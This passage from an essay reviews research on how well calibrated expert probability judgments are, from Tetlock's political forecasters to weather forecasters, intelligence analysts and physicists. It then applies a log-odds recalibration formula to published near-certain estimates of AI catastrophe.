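According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to assign probabilities of 0 and 100 percent. They also predicted change too often, while foxes tended to expect modest change or none. Hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own specialties were especially weak, apparently because knowing more gave them more ways to defend what they already thought. *Forecasting tournaments* reports that experts with a high need for closure, meaning a strong wish to have questions settled, were especially likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on long-range forecasts in their own field.

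LeCompte adds that hedgehogs tended to be wrong more often than right when they were boldest. This is hard to reconcile with the 27 percent failure rate for sure things, many of which must have come from hedgehogs, unless "boldest" refers to a narrower set of forecasts, such as confident predictions of upheaval. Either way, the 27 percent is an average over 284 people, and a sure thing from a hedgehog probably deserved less trust than one from a fox.

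The most striking difference appeared after a forecast failed. Tetlock used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how far the experts should have changed their minds, given the odds they had stated beforehand. In an invented example, an expert is 80 percent sure that her theory of a regime is right and a rival's is wrong. She gives the regime a 90 percent chance of surviving the year if she is right and a 30 percent chance if the rival is. If the regime falls, her odds should go from 4 to 1 down to 4 × (0.10 / 0.70), or about 0.57 to 1, so her confidence in her theory should drop by 44 percentage points, from 80 percent to 36 percent.

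According to both Collins and LeCompte, foxes surprised by an outcome moved about 59 percent of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs about 19 percent. In the example, a fox would end up at 54 percent and a hedgehog at 72, still fairly confident in a theory whose prediction had just failed. Some hedgehogs moved the wrong way and became more confident. When their forecasts came true, though, hedgehogs moved 80 percent of the prescribed distance and foxes 60. A hedgehog who keeps updating much more after successes than after failures will drift towards certainty even if the evidence is evenly balanced.

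Tschoegl, who worked for six years as a bank economist in Tokyo, and Armstrong defend hedgehogs. They argue that people who buy forecasts want to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. They suggest consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one, and taking the average and the spread of all six forecasts. On this view, a hedgehog is useful because he sincerely argues for an outlying position, and he would be less useful if he moved towards the consensus. This is a good reason to listen to hedgehogs, but someone using this scheme gives the pessimist's number a weight of one in six rather than adopting it. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock answer another defender of hedgehogs, saying that all his arguments had already been discussed in the 2005 book or in a symposium on it five years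 later.

When Tetlock asked experts to imagine detailed scenarios, foxes in particular raised their probability estimates for each one so much that the total for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes came to well over 100 percent. A vivid story about an outcome made it seem more likely, especially if the story involved change rather than continuity. Open-mindedness does not prevent this error and may make it worse.

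Tetlock's findings do not allow a reader to infer someone's style of thinking from the size of their estimate. A fox can arrive at 95 percent, and whether a believer in AI catastrophe is a hedgehog depends on how that person reasons.

### Hard questions, near misses and the chimpanzee

The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, accepts that experts are overconfident but thinks the sample of questions was badly skewed. Tetlock didn't want to waste his experts' time, so he left out questions they would find dumb, the ones on which their field has reached a solid consensus and they would have been both sure and right. The complaint resembles the one about quiz writers who pick misleading items, but Tetlock picked questions because they were open and could not have known which answers would surprise people. The 27 percent therefore measures how often experts who were certain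 turned out to be wrong on questions that specialists consider worth arguing about, and is not a reason to doubt what economists agree on.

Tetlock tested several possible excuses for the experts' errors. LeCompte reports that Tetlock adjusted scores for the difficulty of the questions, which helped both foxes and hedgehogs, but the gap between them remained. He also gave partial credit for near misses. This helped hedgehogs more because they had more misses to excuse, but they caught up with foxes only when the credit was implausibly large.

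These adjustments were meant to test the difference between the two styles, and they don't yield a corrected version of the 27 percent. As a rough estimate, if half of the failed sure things really were near misses and Tetlock had counted those as correct, the failure rate would still be 13 or 14 percent. Someone who gave an event 7 out of 10 can fairly say that it almost happened, but the near-miss defence relies on bad luck, and a rating of 10 left no room for that.

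The most famous summary of the study is that the average expert was about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock used the comparison himself and admits in the opening chapter of *Superforecasting* that he enjoyed the attention. But he came to think the joke had obscured the finding that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions. Experts beat chance most easily on forecasts one year ahead, and their accuracy declined towards chance at three to five years. Tetlock and colleagues say that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he calls it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the book as a reason for ignoring experts on Brexit.

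The scoring rules help explain how experts can know a good deal and still score little better than a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Exactly one of them always happens, so its calibration is perfect, its discrimination is zero, and its Brier score is 0.222, where lower is better. An expert who always gives one outcome a probability of 1 and the others 0, and who is wrong 27 percent of the time, has a discrimination score of 0.079, which reflects knowledge the chimpanzee lacks. But the expert's overconfidence produces a calibration error of 0.036, which cancels nearly half of that advantage and leaves a Brier score of 0.18. If such an expert were wrong more than a third of the time, the chimpanzee would score better.

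Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules that projected the recent past forward outperformed the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. The experts did outperform a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

### The forecasts that came due in 2022

Most of the forecasts in the 2005 book looked five years ahead or less. But in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had also asked small groups of forecasters about events up to 25 years away, and in 2022 he and three colleagues could score the answers. Both sets of questions were about subjects that change slowly. One was about whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion, and the other was about whether particular borders would change or secessions would succeed.

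The samples were small, with 13 people answering in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 respondents were specialists in nuclear proliferation. In 1997, 11 were specialists in proliferation and nine in borders and secession. The rest were well-educated generalists. They spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries in the nuclear set changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

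The specialists forecast nuclear proliferation more accurately than the generalists. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years, while the generalists gave 52 percent. For the countries that didn't, the specialists gave 9 percent and the generalists 13 percent. The specialists' Brier score at 25 years was 0.05 and the generalists' was 0.08. A rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.10. The specialists had no advantage on borders, where both groups scored 0.15 at 25 years.

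Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the physics and engineering needed for a nuclear bomb rest on firmer principles than the politics of secession. They concede much of the objection that they picked slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period, and that anyone who read a good newspaper could have ruled out Sweden as a future nuclear power. But the specialists' advantage remained when Tetlock and colleagues scored only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, where ruling out Sweden doesn't help.

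They had also expected specialists to raise too many alarms, since a proliferation expert has a professional interest in proliferation seeming likely. The results were the opposite. In the table, a forecast above 50 percent is a false alarm if the event didn't happen, and a forecast below 50 percent is a miss if it did.

| Forecasters | False alarms, as a share of forecasts above 50% | Misses, as a share of forecasts below 50% |
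|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 23% (15 of 66) | 2% |
| Generalists on proliferation | 45% (37 of 83) | 4% |
| Border specialists | 24% (18 of 74) | 9% |
| Generalists on borders | 27% (41 of 151) | 10% |

When proliferation specialists said a country would probably acquire nuclear weapons, they were right about three-quarters of the time. In at least one field, then, people who had built their careers around a danger judged it more accurately than outsiders did and overestimated it less.

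These false-alarm rates cover every forecast from 60 to 100 percent, so they aren't comparable to the 27 percent from the 2005 book. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread forecasts evenly over that range would have a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, so 23 or 24 percent is no sign of overconfidence, though the generalists' 45 percent is. Tetlock and colleagues don't separate out the forecasts at 90 or 100 percent.

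The forecasters' calibration scores also don't show how often their claims of certainty were wrong. The scores were excellent, with an error of 0.002 or 0.003 in every group, but only about 6 percent of the forecasts were above 50 percent. If 1 percent of the forecasts had claimed certainty and 27 percent of those had failed, they would have added only 0.0007 to the calibration error. The scores are therefore compatible with claims of certainty failing as often as in the original study, or never failing.

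The bottom of the scale is more informative, because 65 percent of the judgments were zeros. The forecasters again had only eleven points to choose from, and when some complained, Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they felt closer to zero than to 10 percent. Across both subjects there were 393 misses among some 6,500 forecasts. If all the misses had been zeros, about 9 percent of the zeros would have been wrong. The true figure must be lower, since some of the misses had probabilities of 10 to 40 percent. This compares well with the 15 percent in the earlier study, but the events were also rarer. Someone who answered zero to every question would have been wrong about 12 percent of the time.

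In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave an average of 5 percent for the next ten years and 11 percent for the next 25, while generalists gave 13 and 18 percent. For the next hundred years the two groups nearly agreed, at 40 and 42 percent. The specialists' estimates are more consistent with a constant risk over time. At a constant risk, 11 percent over 25 years implies about 37 percent over a century, close to the specialists' 40, whereas 18 percent implies about 55, well above the generalists' 42.

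No nuclear war happened, so the specialists have the better (lower) Brier scores so far, 0.01 against the generalists' 0.06 over the two periods that had ended by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. One run of history can't show whether the risk was 5 percent a year and everyone was lucky, or a billion times smaller. For catastrophes, they recommend replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it 10 percent gets a penalty of 2.3, one who gave it 1 percent gets 4.6, and one who gave it zero gets an infinite penalty. A forecaster who was certain of a disaster that never came also gets an infinite penalty.

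## Where near-certain professional judgments hold up and where they fail

About a quarter of the outcomes that Tetlock's political experts called certain did not happen. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players have much better records, and one group of intelligence analysts was right more often than its stated confidence implied. The usual explanation for good calibration is fast, clear feedback on many similar cases, but this fits some of the records well and others badly.

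### Weather forecasters and bridge players

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction carry a number showing the forecaster's confidence in it. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the results for 1,951 of his own predictions. Those he rated "almost certain to be verified" came true 98.5 percent of the time, or odds of about 66 to 1, compared with 93.8 percent for his normal predictions and 78.7 percent for his doubtful ones. His ratings stood for phrases rather than probabilities, so nobody can say exactly how well calibrated he was. Dry summer days in Perth are also not hard to predict, but his "almost certain" predictions were still far more reliable than those of political experts.

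American forecasters later stated actual probabilities. The US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts nationwide from April 1967 to March 1968, and Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce calibration curves that are each based on more than 16,800 of these forecasts. For the period immediately after the forecast, stated probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points. For the period two periods later, the average difference was 5 points. Calibration at the top of the scale got noticeably worse with lead time, but this had little effect on the average because forecasters also used high probabilities less often.

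Weather forecasters were once less well calibrated. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect hedging, since people are quicker to blame a forecaster for unexpected rain than for predicted rain that never falls. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the later improvement to years of practice with probabilities, and to the Weather Bureau's data coming from real work rather than experiments.

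Murphy and his colleague Robert Winkler also gave two forecasters a less familiar task, estimating the probability that the next day's high would fall within a narrow band around their best guess. The forecasters' probabilities were too high at every level they used. There were only 241 judgments, and other forecasters have done well with temperature ranges, so the result suggests at most that skill at forecasting rain may not carry over even to temperature.

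Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, list the advantages weather forecasters have. They have plenty of data, including the output of statistical models, and get detailed feedback and constant practice at quantifying their uncertainty. The public also gives them a reason to care about the results. For some kinds of weather, their judgment has outperformed the available statistical techniques.

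Bridge offers similar advantages. Before playing the cards, the two sides bid for a contract, which is a promise to win a certain number of tricks. A few minutes later everyone knows whether the side that won the bidding kept its promise. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed. The experts were very well calibrated and the amateurs less so.

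### Intelligence analysts who didn't keep score

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, using nine values from 0 to 10 out of 10. A typical forecast gave a 1 out of 10 chance that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened.

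The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Where they were miscalibrated, they were mostly too cautious, by 7.6 percentage points on average. Mandel and Barnes don't report a separate hit rate for forecasts of 90 percent or more, but the correction they fitted to the whole scale turns a stated 90 percent into about 99 percent, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to roughly 126 to 1.

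I would not lean on the 126, because a smooth curve fitted to every forecast need not be right at the ends.

The coding adds uncertainty too. Two experts who coded the same 50 forecasts agreed on 90 percent of them, so the data can't reliably distinguish a hit rate of 97 percent from one of 99. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear. Overconfidence at the top of the scale still looks very unlikely.

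The analysts' good calibration may partly reflect easy questions. A war between two particular countries within six months seldom happens, and the researchers note in Policy Options that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time. But the analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that experts rated as harder, the reverse of the hard-easy effect. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for easy topics as the main reason.

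The usual explanation doesn't fit this record well, because the analysts had no systematic feedback. Most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy at all, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains the record instead. Tetlock's experts knew that he would pool their answers anonymously. An analyst, however, has to defend each forecast to a manager, and often to other officials, before it reaches a skeptical reader in government, so the final number is partly a group product.

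Accountability may have made the analysts cautious without making them well calibrated. They could tell likely events from unlikely ones better than they realized, but nobody showed them their track record. If that explanation is right, feedback still matters, and the lack of it left the analysts underconfident, which is less dangerous than being overconfident.

### The Good Judgment tournaments

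In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, began a forecasting tournament among five research groups. Tetlock helped lead the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. The volunteers forecast events such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date, and could update their probabilities until each question closed.

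*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. On average, the volunteers were 65.4 percent confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time. That gap is far smaller than in most laboratory studies, although IARPA had chosen the questions to be difficult.

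At the top of the scale, however, forecasts at 95 percent confidence came true 90 percent of the time, while forecasts at 100 percent, which made up 7.8 percent of the total, came true only 84 percent of the time. In the 1977 experiments, accuracy had at least risen with the stated odds, but here it fell between 95 and 100 percent confidence.

Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them early in a question's life. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to a batter swinging for a home run. IARPA's selection of questions probably contributed, because it rejected questions whose answer it thought less than 10 or more than 90 percent likely. If its judgment was sound, almost nobody had good grounds for certainty on the first day. Like Tetlock's 27 percent, the 84 percent applies only to open questions. It also rests on only 344 of them, and one surprising outcome could make hundreds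 of forecasts wrong at once.

The scoring did little to discourage false certainty, and payment didn't depend on accuracy. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the project used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2. On a yes-or-no question, someone who says 90 percent scores 0.02 if right and 1.62 if wrong, and someone who says 100 percent scores 0 or 2. A forecaster whose certain answers are right 84 percent of the time would average 0.32 on them by saying 100 percent and 0.27 by saying 84 percent. That difference is small enough to miss, and a lucky run of bold forecasts could move someone up the leaderboard.

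Away from the extremes, the volunteers' numbers were quite informative. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 of the project's forecasts to the vaguer categories used in intelligence reports, which consistently made them less accurate.

After the first year of this tournament, Mellers and colleagues took the five best performers from each of 12 experimental conditions, 60 people and roughly the top 2 percent, and placed them in five elite teams of 12. These superforecasters' scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had put them at the top. In the first week of a question they averaged 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone, and in the last week 0.07 against 0.26. A forecaster who always says 50-50 on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

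Working in elite teams with other strong forecasters may have offset some decline in accuracy, which complicates the comparison. Forecasters were also selected for accuracy across the whole probability scale, on questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. This process did not specifically select people whose near-certain forecasts were reliable, and it couldn't test anyone on events decades away.

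### Doctors, economists and physicists

Clinicians have a worse reputation for calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stuart Oskamp showed 200 personality-test profiles to 28 psychology students, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists. The participants judged whether each profile came from a psychiatric or a medical patient and stated how sure they were. All three groups were overconfident overall, though underconfident on the easy profiles. In a 1981 study of patients with coughs, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that doctors greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia.

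Doctors see thousands of patients, so lack of practice can't explain their poor calibration. Mandel and Barnes point out that when a patient recovers, the doctor has little reason to question the diagnosis. The patient may have had something else and recovered anyway.

Economists get clearer feedback, because governments publish the growth and inflation figures they try to predict. Yet Sandy Campbell and Don Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found that participants in a long-running American survey were on average 53 percent confident in their forecasts but right 23 percent of the time. Those averages cover all levels of confidence, so they don't give a failure rate for near-certain forecasts, but they suggest that regular feedback isn't enough to make forecasters well calibrated.

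In engineering and risk analysis, some practitioners test an expert's confidence before relying on it. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts give ranges for unknown quantities, such as the failure rate of a component, and also for quantities whose true values the analyst already knows. The final estimate gives little or no weight to experts whose ranges miss the known values too often.

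Overconfidence is hardest to explain away in physics, where researchers have excellent theories and publish a margin of error with every measurement. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986) reviewed historical measurements of the fundamental constants, along with their recommended values, and found that the reported margins had consistently been too small. Part of the margin covers the scatter of repeated readings, which statistics handles well. The rest covers possible flaws in the apparatus or the method, which physicists must estimate by judgment.

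David Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and other fields. He looked at how far apart two measurements of the same quantity were, relative to their stated margins of error. If errors followed the usual bell curve, a disagreement of five standard deviations would turn up about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found them up to 100,000 times more often, or several in every hundred comparisons at worst. A disagreement shows only that at least one of the two results is off, so the failure rate per measurement may be about half as high, which is still far too high to support a claim of one in a million.

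These scientists were careful with their arithmetic, but they assumed they had thought of every important source of error, and the stated margin didn't include the chance that they had missed one.

### Does feedback explain the difference?

The table sets the quality of the feedback beside the quality of the calibration.

| Judges and subject | Feedback | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters on rain | Within a day or so | Good |
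| Expert bridge players on contracts | Within minutes | Good |
| Bridge players on their own results | After each session | Overconfident |
| Blackjack dealers on how often hands occur | Constant | No better than lay people |
| Economists on growth and inflation | When official figures appear | Overconfident |
| Good Judgment volunteers | When questions close, after about four months | Good overall, poor when certain |
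| Canadian intelligence analysts | Nothing systematic | Underconfident |
| Clinical psychologists on test profiles | None during the first test | Overconfident |

The two bridge results are the most useful pair to compare because they involve the same game. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) covers competitive players who predicted their results before a session. They knew how good they were relative to the others and remembered their past results without bias, but they were still overconfident. Hope can influence a player's prediction about their own session more than their judgment of a contract, which involves weighing the cards.

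The dealers got more feedback than anyone, from thousands of hands a week. Wright and colleagues cite the suggestion that the dealers never learned from it because they had no motive to pay attention. A dealer's job doesn't depend on knowing how often a certain hand comes up.

Experiments provide stronger evidence than this mixed table that feedback improves calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues report a 1958 study in which Joe and Pauline Adams showed 14 people their own calibration curves after each of five sessions of judging word pairs. The participants' calibration errors fell by 48 percent on average, while those of six people without such feedback rose by 36 percent. After Oskamp gave some of his students similar training, their average confidence fell from 78 to 74 percent, but they were right only 68 percent of the time, so more than half of the overconfidence remained.

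The Good Judgment volunteers received scores throughout the tournament, yet Moore and colleagues found that people with three years' experience were about as well calibrated as people with one. An hour of training before the first forecast helped more. Among people who worked alone, those who had the training were overconfident by 2.0 points, compared with 4.3 for those who didn't. The training taught them to ask how often similar things had happened before and warned them about overconfidence. The students in Konstanz had ignored a warning given without such advice, so the improvement probably came from the advice to consider similar cases.

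Feedback improves calibration when people attend to it, but some people have good records without it and others have poor records despite it. It is also least effective for near-certain judgments, the kind at issue in this dispute. Someone whose 99 percent claims come true 95 percent of the time will be wrong about once in 20 such claims, and could easily make a dozen without an error. Only people who make hundreds of near-certain judgments, as weather forecasters do, can learn the difference between 95 and 99 percent from experience.

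### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Nobody has been able to practise predicting AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky has thought about the subject for more than two decades, but he has been studying a single case, while a weather forecaster learns from thousands of cases with known outcomes. People who give very low estimates have no better record on the question.

There is some evidence that practice on other subjects could make up for this. In another of the Adamses' experiments, eight people got calibration feedback while judging coloured dots, general statements and weights, and then did better than an untrained group on word pairs. But Moore and colleagues describe two longer training studies in which the benefits generalized only to a limited extent. A good score on other forecasts is a reason to take someone's AI estimate more seriously, but next year's elections and superintelligence are much less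 alike than the tasks in the Adamses' experiment.

Feedback on the catastrophe itself would come too late to help. People also act on forecasts, which can distort the feedback they get. Wright and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which a busy waiter gives bad service to customers he thinks look like poor tippers. They leave small tips, and he concludes that he was right. Warnings about AI could instead prevent a forecast from being tested. If they persuade governments to stop the development of superintelligence, the absence of a disaster will not be evidence for or against Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim.

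Shorter-term predictions about AI can be checked against what happens, so they can provide some feedback. They test a person's understanding of the technology more directly than they test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

The time horizon for AI catastrophe is also much longer than in the forecasts with good track records. Rain forecasts covered a day or two, the Canadian analysts looked up to about a year ahead, and the Good Judgment questions stayed open for 549 days at most. Weather forecasters gave high probabilities less often as the lead time grew. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a long horizon doesn't always add uncertainty, since anyone can be sure that a person alive today will be dead in 200 years. Their critics dispute that the fate of humanity after superintelligence is that kind of question.

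For events too far off to check, Wright and colleagues recommend making sure that probabilities are at least coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. They acknowledge that this guarantees little, since in their own studies people whose probabilities were more coherent were no better calibrated than others.

Incentives are harder to assess. People who publish near-certain estimates face skeptical audiences, as the Canadian analysts did, and have to answer objections in public. But an analyst's manager could insist on a lower number before the report went out, and no one has that power over someone writing a book. Fear of one kind of error can also skew an estimate. The Salt Lake City forecasters probably overstated the chance of rain because a missed storm brought more complaints than a dry day. A writer who thinks a missed warning about AI would be far worse than a false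 alarm has a similar reason to estimate too high, while an executive raising money to build the technology has a reason to estimate too low.

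## Turning a record of past errors into a corrected probability

The simplest way to correct a near-certain estimate is to find out how often similar estimates came true and use that figure instead. When Good Judgment volunteers assigned a forecast a 95 percent probability, they were right 90 percent of the time, so someone who hears a volunteer say 95 percent should believe 90. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) sets out the underlying rule that a decision maker who hears from only one expert should adopt that expert's probability if the expert is well calibrated, and otherwise recalibrate it first.

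The rule assumes that the listener knows nothing that distinguishes this claim from the others in the record, which is rarely quite true. The volunteers' extreme forecasts were least accurate soon after a question opened, so 90 percent is probably too high for a forecast made on the first day. A listener who has already read the result in a newspaper should ignore the volunteer's record.

Usually, the listener also knows something about how plausible the claim was to begin with. Suppose a neighbour is right about 80 percent of the birds she is 95 percent sure she saw. If she is 95 percent sure she saw a sparrow and equally sure she saw a golden eagle, her record is the same for both, but hardly anyone would give both sightings 80 percent. That figure is an average over mostly ordinary birds, so it is too low for the sparrow and far too high for the eagle. A usable correction therefore requires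 both the speaker's record and a starting probability, which is the probability the listener would have given the claim before hearing from the speaker.

### The correction on log-odds

Researchers usually do the calculation in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50 percent is 0 in log-odds, 95 percent is 2.94 and 5 percent is −2.94. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so no adjustment can push an estimate past 0 or 100 percent. With every quantity in log-odds, the correction is

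corrected = start + b × (stated − start)

The number b is estimated from the speaker's record. If b is 1, the listener accepts the stated figure. If b is between 0 and 1, the speaker is overconfident, and the corrected figure lies between the starting figure and the stated one. If b is above 1, the speaker is underconfident, and the corrected figure is further from the starting figure than the stated one is. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, likewise interprets a slope above 1 as a sign that prices are too close to 50 percent. The correction that Mandel and Barnes fitted to the Canadian intelligence analysts has a b of about 2.2 and turns 90 percent into about 99.

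When forecasts contain no information, b should be close to 0, so every corrected estimate stays close to the starting value. *BRcal* (2024), which presents software for recalibrating forecasts, describes a study of hockey predictions in which recalibration moved randomly generated forecasts almost all the way to the base rate of 0.53.

The formula has a long history in psychology. *Dissecting Bayes*, a study of how people judge probabilities from small samples, takes it from Zhang and Maloney and uses it in the opposite direction, to describe how a true probability becomes a distorted estimate. Solving that equation for the true probability gives an equation of the same form. The start is then the one probability the speaker estimates correctly, and the distortion grows with distance from it.

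Multiplying by b also has a theoretical justification. The difference between the stated figure and the baseline represents the evidence the speaker claims to have, and b is the share of it that the listener should accept. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives this share as 2m/v for a single expert, where m is how far the expert's log-odds lie, on average, on the correct side of the baseline, and v is the variance of those log-odds. An expert with an m of 1.5 and a v of 10 would have a b of 0.3. Such an expert leans the right way on average, but their estimates vary so widely that an extreme one is weak evidence.

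### Fitting b to the 1977 answers

The 1977 experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein provide a value for b. In the fourth experiment, answers that people gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 80 percent of the time. With two possible answers to each question, a listener who knew nothing else would start at 50 percent, or 0 in log-odds. Odds of 100 to 1 are 4.61 in log-odds, and a hit rate of 80 percent, which is 4 to 1, is 1.39. So

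b = 1.39 / 4.61 = 0.30

With this value, every tenfold increase in the stated odds only doubles the odds that the speaker is right. The table compares the formula's results with the hit rates in the same experiment.

| Stated odds | Observed hit rate | Hit rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 74% | 67% |
| 100:1 | 80% | 80% (used to set b) |
| 1,000:1 | 88% | 89% |
| 1,000,000:1 | 94% | 98% |

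The formula fits closely at odds of 1,000 to 1 and less well at the lowest and highest odds. At a million to one, it predicts about 15 errors in 1,000 answers, but people made 60. The value of b needed to match each row exactly falls from 0.45 at 10 to 1 to 0.20 at a million to one, so each additional zero in the stated odds added less information than the one before.

A listener who ignores this can give an estimate more weight just because it has more nines. The lowest figure that news reports attribute to Yampolskiy is 99.9 percent and the highest is 99.999999 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the formula turns the first into 89 percent and the second into 99.6 percent. But the 1977 subjects were right only 94 percent of the time when they gave odds of a million to one, and there is no reason to think they would have been right 99.6 percent of the time if they had written two more zeros.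 *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* leaves out near-certain contracts for a related reason, because the smallest possible change in their price makes a huge difference in log-odds. The formula cannot correct a stated 100 percent, because its log-odds are infinite and stay infinite when multiplied by any positive b. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says it is generally unreasonable to use 0 or 1 as a probability.

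### Where the estimate starts

If a stated 95 percent chance of AI catastrophe is corrected in the same way as a 1977 quiz answer, the result depends on the starting probability, even for the same speaker with the same record of overconfidence. With a starting probability of 50 percent, the corrected log-odds are 0.30 × 2.94 = 0.88, or 71 percent. With a starting probability of 5 percent, they are −2.94 + 0.30 × 5.89 = −1.17, or 24 percent. The table gives the results for other starting probabilities and stated figures.

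| Starting probability | Stated 95% | Stated 99% | Stated 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 14% | 24% |
| 5% | 24% | 34% | 51% |
| 20% | 48% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 71% | 80% | 89% |

A speaker who moves from 5 percent to 95 percent goes from odds of 1:19 to 19:1, which requires evidence 361 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The correction reduces that factor to about 6. A speaker who starts from even odds needs a factor of only 19 to reach 95 percent, and the correction reduces it to 2.4.

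This assumes that the speaker and the listener started from the same probability. If the speaker started at 50 percent and the listener at 5, the speaker is claiming only that the arguments multiply the odds by 19. The listener should then multiply odds of 1 to 19 by the corrected factor of 2.4, which gives 11 percent instead of 24. A reader who wants to correct someone's estimate therefore needs to know what that person believed before considering the arguments, and few people who publish a p(doom) mention their starting estimate.

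The starting probability affects the corrected estimate more than the exact shape of the calibration curve does, at least within the 1977 data. A probability of 95 percent is odds of 19 to 1. Interpolating between the observed hit rates at 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 gives a hit rate at those odds of about 68 percent in the second experiment and 76 percent in the fourth. With a starting probability of 5 percent, those two curves give corrected estimates of 19 and 34 percent. Changing the starting probability from 5 to 50 percent raises either estimate by more than 40 points.

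This is true only because b is small. The corrected log-odds are a weighted average of the log-odds of the stated figure, with weight b, and those of the starting probability, with weight 1 − b, so the starting probability counts for more whenever b is below one half. The Good Judgment volunteers, who were right 90 percent of the time when they said 95, had a b of about 0.75, assuming a starting probability of 50 percent. With that b, a stated 95 percent becomes 81 percent even if the starting probability is 5 percent. A critic who wants to cut the estimate to 24 percent has to show that a forecast of AI catastrophe should be discounted as heavily as a trivia answer and that 5 percent is a reasonable starting probability.

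Calibration studies cannot settle the second point, which starting probability to use. In a two-choice quiz, the design of the questions sets it at 50 percent, regardless of how confident people are. The question of what superintelligence would do to humanity has no built-in starting probability. The critic has to get one from somewhere else, such as the share of past warnings that came true, a survey of researchers or a judgment about the arguments. The parties to the dispute disagree about all of these.

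With a b of 0.30, a stated 95 percent stays above 50 percent after correction only if the starting probability was at least 22 percent. It stays near-certain, at 90 percent or more, only if the starting probability was at least about 87 percent. Someone who accepts the 1977 discount can therefore end up near-certain after hearing another person's 95 percent only if they were almost near-certain beforehand.

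*Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* examines whether researchers can estimate the starting probability for a single question from forecasters' beliefs about what other people believe. Such a method might recover a group's shared starting probability, but it would not show that the group was right to start there. Most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over which starting probability is right.

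### Estimates near zero

The 1977 data also count against confident claims that AI is safe. In 2015 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used them to argue against people who thought the risk was practically zero. The Global Priorities Project had published a calculator that asked users how likely it was that dangerous superintelligences would exist within a century. The choices ran from 90 percent down to 0.01 percent, and some people complained that they couldn't enter one in a million.

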